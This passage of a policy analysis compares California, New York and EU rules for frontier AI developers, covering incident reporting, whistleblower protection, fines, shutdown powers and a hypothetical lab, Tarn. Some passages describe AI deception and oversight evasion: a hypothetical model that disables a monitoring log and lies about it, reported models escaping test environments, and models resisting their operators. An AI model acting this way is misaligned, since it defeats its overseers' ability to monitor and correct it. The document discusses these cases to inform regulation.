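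The audit can also take months to reveal a violation. If Tarn broke its framework in February 2028 and the auditor delivered its report in December, the public might read about the violation in January 2029, after the model had been on sale for 11 months. Neither the auditor nor the agency that receives the report can order a halt. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) lists only monetary penalties, with the same $1 million and $3 million caps as New York.

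Even so, the prospect of an audit should change how companies behave beforehand. A safety team has a better reason to keep records if it knows an outsider will read them next year, and an executive has a better reason not to overrule a test result in writing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill. Other technology groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, arguing that certified auditors and agreed methods do not yet exist. That is fair as of 2026, but it is a weak argument against a duty that starts in 2028, because firms are unlikely to train auditors before anyone is required to hire them.

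California is setting rules for AI auditors before it has a law requiring frontier developers to hire them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two of the state's 2026 measures. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits.

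### Trust, verification and the power to say no

The fullest defence of California's design is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November. According to the report, SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The law mainly produces evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later.

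The first half of that describes the law well. The second half is still mostly an aspiration, since SB 53 requires no audit and sets up no inspectorate, and the report concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". One of the report's contributors now works at Anthropic, an adviser has since gone to OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports. These moves suggest that people who will have to operate the system helped write the report, and they don't make its analysis wrong.

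John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets, defends the same starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He argues that legislators should begin with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. The compute threshold illustrates his concern. The legislature fixed it in 2025, and by the end of 2026 Anthropic was training frontier models below it. A developer can revise its safety framework in a day when the risks change.

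A published safety framework can also change in a day when commercial pressure does. Akerman, another law firm, says the transparency approach leaves the public to judge, and sums it up as "buyer beware". That works tolerably when a product's risks fall on its buyer. But someone harmed by a pathogen that a stranger designed with Tarn's model would have had no chance to read the release report.

ARI concludes that regulation also needs a "fair and clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict, or pause" a model's deployment in the most serious cases. Bailey's argument is about where to start, so he could accept that as a later step. The published frameworks would help an authority with this power, because they show what the labs regard as dangerous. But the authority could not safely use the labs' own thresholds as the trigger for a stop order, because every lab would then have a reason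 to set them higher. The authority would have to start setting thresholds itself.

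## Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers

An authority with the power to stop a model would still have to learn of a problem in time. The release report comes too late, because a developer can publish it on the day of the launch. California and New York also require developers to report serious incidents to the state and to send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. If a developer doesn't disclose a problem, the state depends on employees who are willing to report it.

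### What counts as an incident

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident". The two states define the term almost identically. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
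- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only deception can trigger a report before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied all of Tarn's weights, Tarn would not have to tell either state until the theft led to an injury, and by then the thieves might have been running the model for months. Nor would Tarn have to report a worrying test result as an incident, such as its score of 27 on the biological weapons test.

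The deception category is narrow. Suppose Tarn's model, while writing code for the staff, switches off a monitoring log and tells them that the log is still running. Tarn must report this only if it shows a materially greater risk of a catastrophe on the scale the laws define. Tarn's staff judge that first, and they could decide that one disabled log does not show such a risk.

If the model did the same thing in a test designed to tempt it, Tarn would not have to report it. The reason for this exclusion is that labs run such tests all the time, and a duty to report every bad result might discourage them from looking. But pre-release tests are also where a lab is most likely to catch a deceptive model in time to withhold it.

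The hacks of 2026 showed how much the definition leaves out. California found that the Hugging Face incident did not meet it, and Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the omission was a mistake. The Governor of California cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most of these are probably minor, and an agency that received them all would struggle to find the important ones. Still, the public hears about many near misses only when a company chooses to disclose them, as OpenAI did with the six cases in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

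Chen reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 amended to "expand safeguards" (*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans*, 2026).

An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, as described by the law firm Jones Walker, defined incidents more broadly, covering the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical controls and unauthorized use of a model. The 2026 rewrite replaced that list with California's. The office that administers the Act may still consider "additional reporting" requirements, so it could perhaps issue a regulation requiring developers to report near misses. A developer might object that such a rule bypasses the definition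 the legislature chose.

### How long a developer has

| Rules | What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| New York | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that it occurred |
| California and New York | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovery |
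| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour reporting deadline one of the Act's marked departures from California's law. New York's deadline is shorter, and it can also start earlier, because it runs from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, while California's runs from when the developer discovers the incident.

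The difference could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where engineers saw unauthorized traffic in May but understood its significance only in July. If the incident had qualified and both laws had been in force, New York could have argued that the report was due in May, while OpenAI could have told California that it discovered the incident in July.

The developer sends the 24-hour report to the authority appropriate to the emergency, such as the police. This duty applies only when there has been a critical safety incident, so a developer that merely expects its next model to be dangerous has no duty to report.

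Under the EU Code, the reporting period starts when a signatory learns that its model was, or may have been, involved in an incident. The signatory then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code also covers much smaller harms than the American laws do. A single death can require a report, as can a theft of weights that has hurt nobody. Companies that haven't signed the Code must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the AI Act. The Commission is therefore more likely than the American states to hear about a problem before it becomes a disaster. In 2026 it made inquiries into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

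California may soon require faster incident reports than New York. Expert recommendations published in November would cut California's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

### The states' view of unreleased models

A large frontier developer must also send each state a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risks of using its own frontier models internally. These summaries are due every three months by default, and they are the only regular information either state receives about unreleased models.

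A developer can choose a different reporting schedule if it is reasonable. In California it only has to tell the state in writing, while in New York the office has to agree. A developer that wanted to report once a year could therefore inform California, and the state would have to argue afterwards that the schedule was unreasonable.

Even the default schedule can be too slow to deliver a summary before a model's release. Suppose Tarn, a large frontier developer, finishes a model in early January and assesses the risks of its internal use on 10 January. Tarn's next summary is due on 31 March, so it could release the model on 1 March and send the summary a month later without missing a deadline.

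The statutes specify little about a summary's contents and do not require it to name the model, give test scores or state how many staff use the model and for what. A developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarize, but its safety framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, and it must follow that framework. The penalty for failing to transmit a required document applies to these summaries, as does the ban on misleading statements, so a developer would take a legal risk by sending a reassuring summary of an alarming assessment.

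### Who reads the reports, and what they can do

In California, developers send incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's disaster response. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers file both and members of the public can also report incidents. The agency must review developers' incident reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

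New York's reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes the office as "as-yet-unnamed". The Act takes effect in less than a month.

New York's law lets its office share more than California's does. The office may pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's law lets the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general pass incident reports and reports from protected employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That clause does not mention internal-use summaries, which only staff with "a specific need to know" may see. It is unclear whether the Office of Emergency Services could show the attorney general a summary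 that suggested a lab was breaking the law.

Public-records laws in both states exempt the reports and summaries, so journalists can't request them. California will publish anonymized annual incident totals starting in 2027, and New York will do so starting in 2028. Secrecy makes candid reports more likely and protects some details that would help attackers. But it also prevents a worrying summary from creating public pressure on the lab, and the rest of the transparency system works mainly through that pressure.

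Neither recipient can issue a stop order. An official who read in a summary that Tarn's model had started evading its monitors could call Tarn, ask questions and urge it to wait, and could also alert someone with more power. For a California official, that might best be the federal government, since federal export controls took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. The November recommendations would let the state itself order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but that is still a proposal.

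### Whom California protects

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who makes certain disclosures, or from using a contract or policy to prevent those disclosures. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. CalMatters (2025) gives Google and OpenAI as examples of their employers. A biosecurity tester at Tarn would qualify, but an engineer who works on the sales software probably would not, even if she saw the same test result.

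The definition excludes contractors and former employees. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California State Assembly in 2025, would have protected contractors, and the November recommendations would add both groups. The gap matters because labs often hire outside specialists to test their models, and people tend to speak most freely after they leave.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk from its work puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". She may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague in a similar role with authority to investigate or fix the problem. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists or to the Office of Emergency Services, so a covered employee who used the office's public portal would have to rely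 on other law for protection.

That other law is mainly section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees in general when they report a breach of the law to a government agency. It could protect the engineer on the sales software if she reported that Tarn had broken its own safety framework. But if the framework were vague enough to permit the release, she might have no violation to report, and SB 53's protection for reporting a danger would not cover her.

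It usually takes an insider, such as an employee, to reveal that a lab failed a test and left the result out. Outsiders can still check a company's website for missing documents. For example, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments covering loss of control and had not done so.

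If the company retaliates, the employee can ask a court for a temporary injunction. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and it must consider whether retaliation would deter her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. At trial, once she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

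These are strong protections for her job. Under this section, the court can order Tarn to take her back, but it cannot stop the launch she warned about.

### New York and Europe

The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. The earlier text, according to Jones Walker, banned retaliation against employees who reported serious risks to the developer or the attorney general, but the rewrite left out this ban.

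New York's general whistleblower law fills much of the gap. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers current employees, former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports of illegal conduct or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for imminent danger and some other circumstances. A contractor who tests models in New York may therefore be better protected than one in California, where most of the leading labs are based.

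Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and people working for suppliers, whatever their role. They must have reasonable grounds to believe their report is true. They can report to an authority without telling the company first, and the AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025.

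The directive also protects European whistleblowers who disclose information publicly, including to the press, if an authority has failed to take appropriate action, normally within three months, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. It protects reports of breaches rather than of dangers in general, but this is less of a limit than it would be in California because the AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks. Releasing a model with a serious unaddressed risk would therefore probably be a breach.

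Whistleblowers outside the EU are harder to protect. Each member state enforces the directive through its own law, and an employee in San Francisco who reports her American employer to EU regulators may have no European court that can protect her job. SB 53 doesn't clearly protect her either, because its list of recipients for protected reports includes federal authorities but no foreign ones.

### Ten days at Tarn

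Suppose that Tarn, a large frontier developer, has adopted a precise framework that forbids it to release a model scoring above 20 on its biological tests until an outside laboratory has confirmed the safeguards. Ines, who runs the tests, records a score of 27. The founder decides to launch in ten days without the laboratory's confirmation.

Ines tells her manager on the first day. SB 53 protects that conversation, but the manager works for the founder and may do nothing. On the second day she uses the anonymous internal channel that the law requires large developers to have. The company has to update her monthly, so the first update could come nearly three weeks after the launch. It must also share such reports with its directors at least quarterly, except with any director accused in the report, but the founder can replace the others.

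On the third day she calls the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. Someone there has to recognize that a score of 27 matters, find a lawyer and probably an outside scientist, and obtain documents from Tarn. SB 53 sets no deadline for any of this and does not require the attorney general to respond to her. The state can move slowly even when the facts are public. Attorney General Rob Bonta did not sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack until November 2026, about four months after the company's own audit.

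She also gives her warning before the clearest violation occurs. Tarn breaks its framework when it releases the model, so on the third day the attorney general has evidence of a plan, and perhaps of a danger, but no completed breach to penalize. Tarn could still rewrite the framework before the launch. The attorney general could call the founder, which might be enough to stop the launch, or send the report to the Office of Emergency Services, which has no power to stop it.

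Unless someone persuades the founder otherwise, Tarn releases the model on the tenth day. If Tarn then fires Ines, a judge could order her reinstatement while the model remains on sale.

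## Fines and court orders in California and New York

Once Tarn releases its model in breach of its own framework, the attorneys general of California and New York can sue it for fines. The two states' frontier AI laws provide for no other court remedy.

### Two short clauses

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces California's penalty clause, which is two sentences long. A large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it does any of the following:

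- fails to publish or transmit a required document, or produces one that does not comply with the law
- makes one of the false or misleading statements that the law bans
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own safety framework

The fine depends on how severe the violation was and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to recover it.

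Section 1427 of the rewritten RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, lists the same four grounds. It caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It gives private parties no right to sue over a violation, and lets a developer argue that someone else, such as a customer who misused the model, caused the harm.

Neither clause mentions an injunction. A judge who finds that Tarn broke its framework can order the company to pay, but the clause provides no basis for ordering it to withdraw the model or finish the tests. Section 1424 of the RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law, so New York's attorney general could still seek an injunction under the state's general consumer protection statutes. California's attorney general has similar statutes. But breaking a safety framework may not be enough to meet those statutes' requirements.

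Both laws cap the fine for each violation, but neither explains what counts as one violation, so the total can depend heavily on how violations are counted. A missing release report is plainly one violation. But suppose Tarn's framework requires an outside laboratory's confirmation, a board vote and a written risk assessment, and Tarn skips all three before a single launch. An attorney general would count three violations, while Tarn would count one. The state might also try to count each day the model stays on sale as a separate violation. That argument looks weak in New York, because the Act sets a daily fine for a missing disclosure statement but not for these violations.

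Courts have sometimes counted violations in ways that multiply the fine. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person to whom the sellers had made misrepresentations. But the maximum penalty in that case was $2,500 per violation, and a judge would probably hesitate to fine a lab $1 million for each person who read a misleading blog post.

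New York's $3 million cap for "subsequent" violations could apply to every violation after the first, or only to those that come after a court has already found a violation. If Tarn commits five violations and the state proves them all in one lawsuit, the maximum under the first reading would be $13 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other four. Under the second reading, it would be $5 million, the same as in California.

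### What a million dollars means to a frontier lab

Only companies with revenue above $500 million a year, including their affiliates' revenue, can owe these penalties. Many of the companies the laws cover are far larger. The table shows how long a company takes to earn the amount of each penalty, including a year of New York's $1,000 daily charge for not filing a disclosure statement.

| Annual revenue | $1 million | $3 million | $365,000 |
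|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17.5 hours | 53 hours | 6.4 hours |
| $50 billion | 10.5 minutes | 32 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| $350 billion | 90 seconds | 4.5 minutes | 33 seconds |

The last row is roughly the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

A lab deciding whether to wait can more usefully compare the fine with the cost of delay. If the outside laboratory needs two months to confirm Tarn's safeguards, and Tarn expects the model to bring in $20 million a month, waiting would cost Tarn up to $40 million in sales. If Tarn instead releases the model now and commits one violation in each state, it would face $2 million in fines if both attorneys general sued and won the maximum.

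Under the reading of New York's clause that is worst for Tarn, California and New York would each have to prove 11 violations for the fines alone to make waiting cheaper. That assumes Tarn is certain to lose. If Tarn thinks it has only a 50% chance of paying, each state would have to prove about twice as many.

A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over its internal test results, and a proven violation could frighten off customers or complicate a sale of shares. These consequences may well hurt the company more than the fine, especially if it sells to banks or governments, but most of them come after the model is released.

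Both clauses tie the fine to the severity of the violation, so a court could impose a small fine under a high cap. A low cap therefore mainly protects developers in serious cases and makes little difference in minor ones. This weakens one argument for a low cap, which is that many of the violations are paperwork failures and $30 million would be out of proportion to a late summary.

According to the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, California legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

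### The shutdown bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047, the 2024 bill that preceded SB 53, would have given California much stronger powers. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million and had no revenue test, so Tarn's $150 million run would have qualified even without the founder's logistics company.

The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* required that, before training began, a developer be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. The developer also had to write down in detail when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether a sudden one might disrupt critical infrastructure.

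The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. They could use such a model only for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. Tarn's staff could have tested a dangerous model but not used it to write the company's software. No American state has enacted a comparable limit on internal use.

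Under the bill, the attorney general could sue over any violation and ask for an injunction. If Tarn had started training a model without a way to shut it down, a judge could have halted the run until Tarn had one. The bill therefore applied to training, which the penalty clauses of SB 53 and the RAISE Act barely cover.

Under the bill, most violations by a developer carried a civil penalty only if they caused death, injury or loss of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, which for Tarn would have been $15 million and $45 million. An attorney general who acted before there was any such harm or threat would have relied mainly on the injunction. By contrast, SB 53 allows fines before anyone is hurt but has no injunction clause.

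California's SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train or operate models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, which analyses an earlier version of the bill, lists this among the operators' "know your customer" duties. This ability would have helped if a developer had lost control of its own systems or refused to obey a court.

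Under the bill's shutdown requirement, often called a kill switch, the developer would have decided when to shut down, under conditions it had written itself. No official could have shut a model down directly, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge to overrule the developer. The bill's new Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations and guidance, not individual models.

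OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, called the veto a setback for oversight of companies whose decisions affect public safety.

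Newsom's first objection has some force, as the Claude models trained below the threshold later showed. But it is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, since that law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The best defence of the two decisions is that a crude threshold does less damage in a law that requires reports than in one that can halt a company's work.

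### New York's short-lived ban

In 2025, New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act, a bill with similar powers. It banned any release that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley puts the threshold for such harm at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026) reproduces the Act's enforcement clause, under which the attorney general could recover up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and seek "injunctive or declaratory relief".

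Under that text, New York's attorney general could have acted on a warning like Ines's. Suppose she had told the attorney general on the third day that Tarn's model had scored 27 and that the launch was a week away. The attorney general could have asked a judge for a temporary order against the launch, which courts can issue within days. Tarn would have replied that the Act allowed an injunction for "a violation" and that it had not yet released anything. The state would have answered that courts regularly prevent threatened violations. It would still have needed an expert to explain why a score of 27 made the risk unreasonable, but it would have had a legal rule that it could ask a court to apply.

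The ban seems to have been in force for about eight days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect 90 days later, on 19 March 2026. The rewrite she signed on 27 March removed the ban and the injunction clause, cut the fines by 90% and moved the start date to January 2027.

| | Status | Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Injunction in the enforcement clause | Maximum penalty per violation |
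|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Yes, and on internal use | Yes | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No | $1 million |
| Original RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 | Yes | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Current RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

Commentary on the Act from before 27 March 2026 often describes powers that no longer exist. In *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues correctly report the new caps of $1 million and $3 million, but they add that courts may also issue injunctions. They wrote before the final text came out and relied partly on reports of the negotiations. Counsel Stack's page is more misleading because it labels the old clause as 2026 law. The section number shows the error, since the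 old Act set out penalties in section 1422, which now covers incident reports.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got* (2025) contains a smaller error. It says the compromise replaced the release ban with a duty to provide a warning in the safety plan, but the final text has no such duty. The closest requirement is the release report.

### Why Hochul wanted the change

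Hochul had made the rewrite a condition of signing. In her approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes, she said she signed the bill "on the basis of this agreement" with legislators. She publicly argued for consistency, saying the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

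With a shared standard, a lab can write one framework and one release report for both states, and critics can't as easily dismiss the two large states' rules as a patchwork. But consistency didn't require New York to adopt California's weaker standard. New York could have kept its injunction clause without making any lab write a different document.

The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, had wanted the stronger version. Hochul opened negotiations with a near copy of SB 53, and the sponsors got some of their bill restored, including the 72-hour deadline and the new office. Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". New York's law does go further than SB 53 by requiring faster reporting, but the sponsors lost all the provisions that mattered for stopping a release.

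### A filing that looks like a licence

One part of the rewrite, section 1428, went further than California's law. Under it, a large developer may work on frontier models in New York only if it files the disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* reads this as requiring the filing before development begins. If that is right, section 1428 is the only provision in either state's law that bars a developer from starting training until it has filed with the government.

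But the prohibition ends once the developer files a complete statement and pays, so it isn't a prior approval requirement. The official who receives the statement can't refuse it on the grounds that the model is dangerous. An incomplete statement might not count as filed, but the developer could fix that by completing it.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. Tarn would have to name its founder but would not have to mention the score of 27.

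The penalty for not filing is also small. The charge is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, and the office can also collect the unpaid share of costs. If Tarn trained its model in New York for 106 days without filing, it would owe $106,000, about 0.07% of the cost of the run, on top of its share. The attorney general might be able to add up to $1 million by arguing that the statement is a document the Act requires a developer to "transmit". The office also publishes a list of companies that have filed, so customers could see that Tarn was missing. A large company has little reason to take these risks to avoid filing.

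If the attorney general brought a case under the state's general consumer laws, a court might go further and order Tarn to stop operating in New York until it filed the form. Tarn could end the stoppage the same day by filing and paying.

### What New York could add by regulation

The office could make the statement more useful without new legislation. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which is broader than the statutory list, so the office could perhaps ask each developer how much computing power it plans to use for its next model. Developers must renew the statement after any material change in what they reported, so a plan for a much larger run could require a new one. New York would then learn about some training runs in advance, which neither state does now.

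The office's separate rulemaking power, in section 1429, is less useful for stopping a model. The section's examples of extra requirements, such as follow-up reports after an incident, all concern information.

A regulation requiring the office's approval before a release would probably fail in court. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. The argument against an approval rule would be stronger, since the legislature passed and then repealed a ban on unsafe releases.

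The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the registration portal opened on 10 November and large developers have until 1 January to register.

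The same article reports that Attorney General Letitia James has set up a unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws, and that it is still hiring. In *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, James (2026) says the unit is part of her office's Economic Justice Division. The unit should make lawsuits faster and better informed, because the state will have lawyers who already know what a biological weapons test measures, but it can't add a remedy that the Act leaves out.

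### Both governors reconsider

Newsom and Hochul have each moved back towards powers they had rejected. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) says the order asked experts to consider a kill switch and independent audits. The order did not create a kill switch. Newsom announced the experts on 23 September in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

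Hochul followed within days. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, calls this a "significant about-face", since it came less than a year after she weakened the RAISE Act. Wilson (2026), in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, reports that she has since said AI regulation will be a key topic of her next State of the State address.

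Edwards describes a kill switch as a device that would let AI companies or the government turn off a model in an emergency. A company that runs its model on its own servers can already turn it off, so requiring it to keep that ability would change little for most commercial models. The requirement would matter more for a model that had copied itself elsewhere or was resisting its operators. Letting a state official order a shutdown, and making it unlawful for the company to refuse, would be a larger change. SB 1047 would have required companies to keep the ability to shut down their models and would have let the state seek a shutdown order through the courts, which is slower than an official ordering it directly.

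### OpenAI's promise to two attorneys general

OpenAI has already accepted a stronger check through charity law. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if a charity's directors misuse its assets or abandon its purpose. To reorganize its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, OpenAI needed to be confident that neither state would sue to block the plan.

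The attorneys general of California and Delaware used their bargaining power to obtain several safety commitments from OpenAI. In October 2025, Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement that she did not object. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

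The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require the company to reduce a model's risks and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee does not need to prove a violation of any statute or wait for a judge, so it could stop a launch in a day. If Ines worked at OpenAI, she could take her test result to people with the authority to act on it before the tenth day.

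But the power to order a halt belongs to the committee, not the attorneys general. If the committee approved a dangerous model, Bonta would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had broken its commitments or that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duties, and a judge might be reluctant to second-guess a technical decision. He would have a much stronger case if the company had ignored the committee's order to halt. He could then ask the court to enforce the order, and the Foundation could replace the company's directors.

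The committee's independence is limited too. When the agreements took effect, its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Most of the Foundation's other directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, sat on both, so most of the people who could replace the committee also oversaw the company whose product it might stop. The agreements required only two directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. The commitment to halt releases also does not expressly cover training runs.

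Even in this imperfect arrangement, the attorneys general could ask for safety commitments only because OpenAI held charitable assets and wanted to reorganize. A lab that starts as a business has no such assets and doesn't need their consent to reorganize. Becoming a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic did, does not give attorneys general the same leverage, because such a company is not a charity. Delaware law instead lets shareholders with a large enough stake, usually 2%, sue if directors fail to balance profit against the company's public purpose.

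Tarn's founder set it up as an ordinary company and holds most of the votes, so the lawyers in Bonta's office who supervise charities would have no claim to bring if Ines took the score of 27 to them.

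## The European Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The European Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and it doesn't have to ask a court first. The frontier laws of California and New York don't include this power. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded the labs that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

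The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products built on models, but the meanings carry over to models. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes back or disables what customers already have. For a model that runs on the lab's own servers, the two are almost the same. A lab that has published the weights can withdraw the model by taking down the download page, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. A restriction is milder and might limit the model to vetted customers or switch off one function in the EU.

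### From a conversation to a test

Suppose Tarn has launched its model in Europe with the biological test score of 27 and without the outside laboratory's confirmation. The AI Office would probably begin by talking to the company. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Officials could ask what safeguards Tarn had added, and Tarn could agree to finish the laboratory's checks. This is probably the fastest way to change a cooperative lab's behaviour, but it doesn't work if the lab refuses to keep talking.

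The Commission can then demand the documents that providers must already keep and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply, according to *Article 91* in its online edition of the Act. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for wrong or incomplete answers. The Act leaves the length of the deadline to the Commission.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under EU competition law, a company can ignore a simple request without penalty, but it can be penalised for sending a misleading answer. The AI Act also allows fines for not answering.

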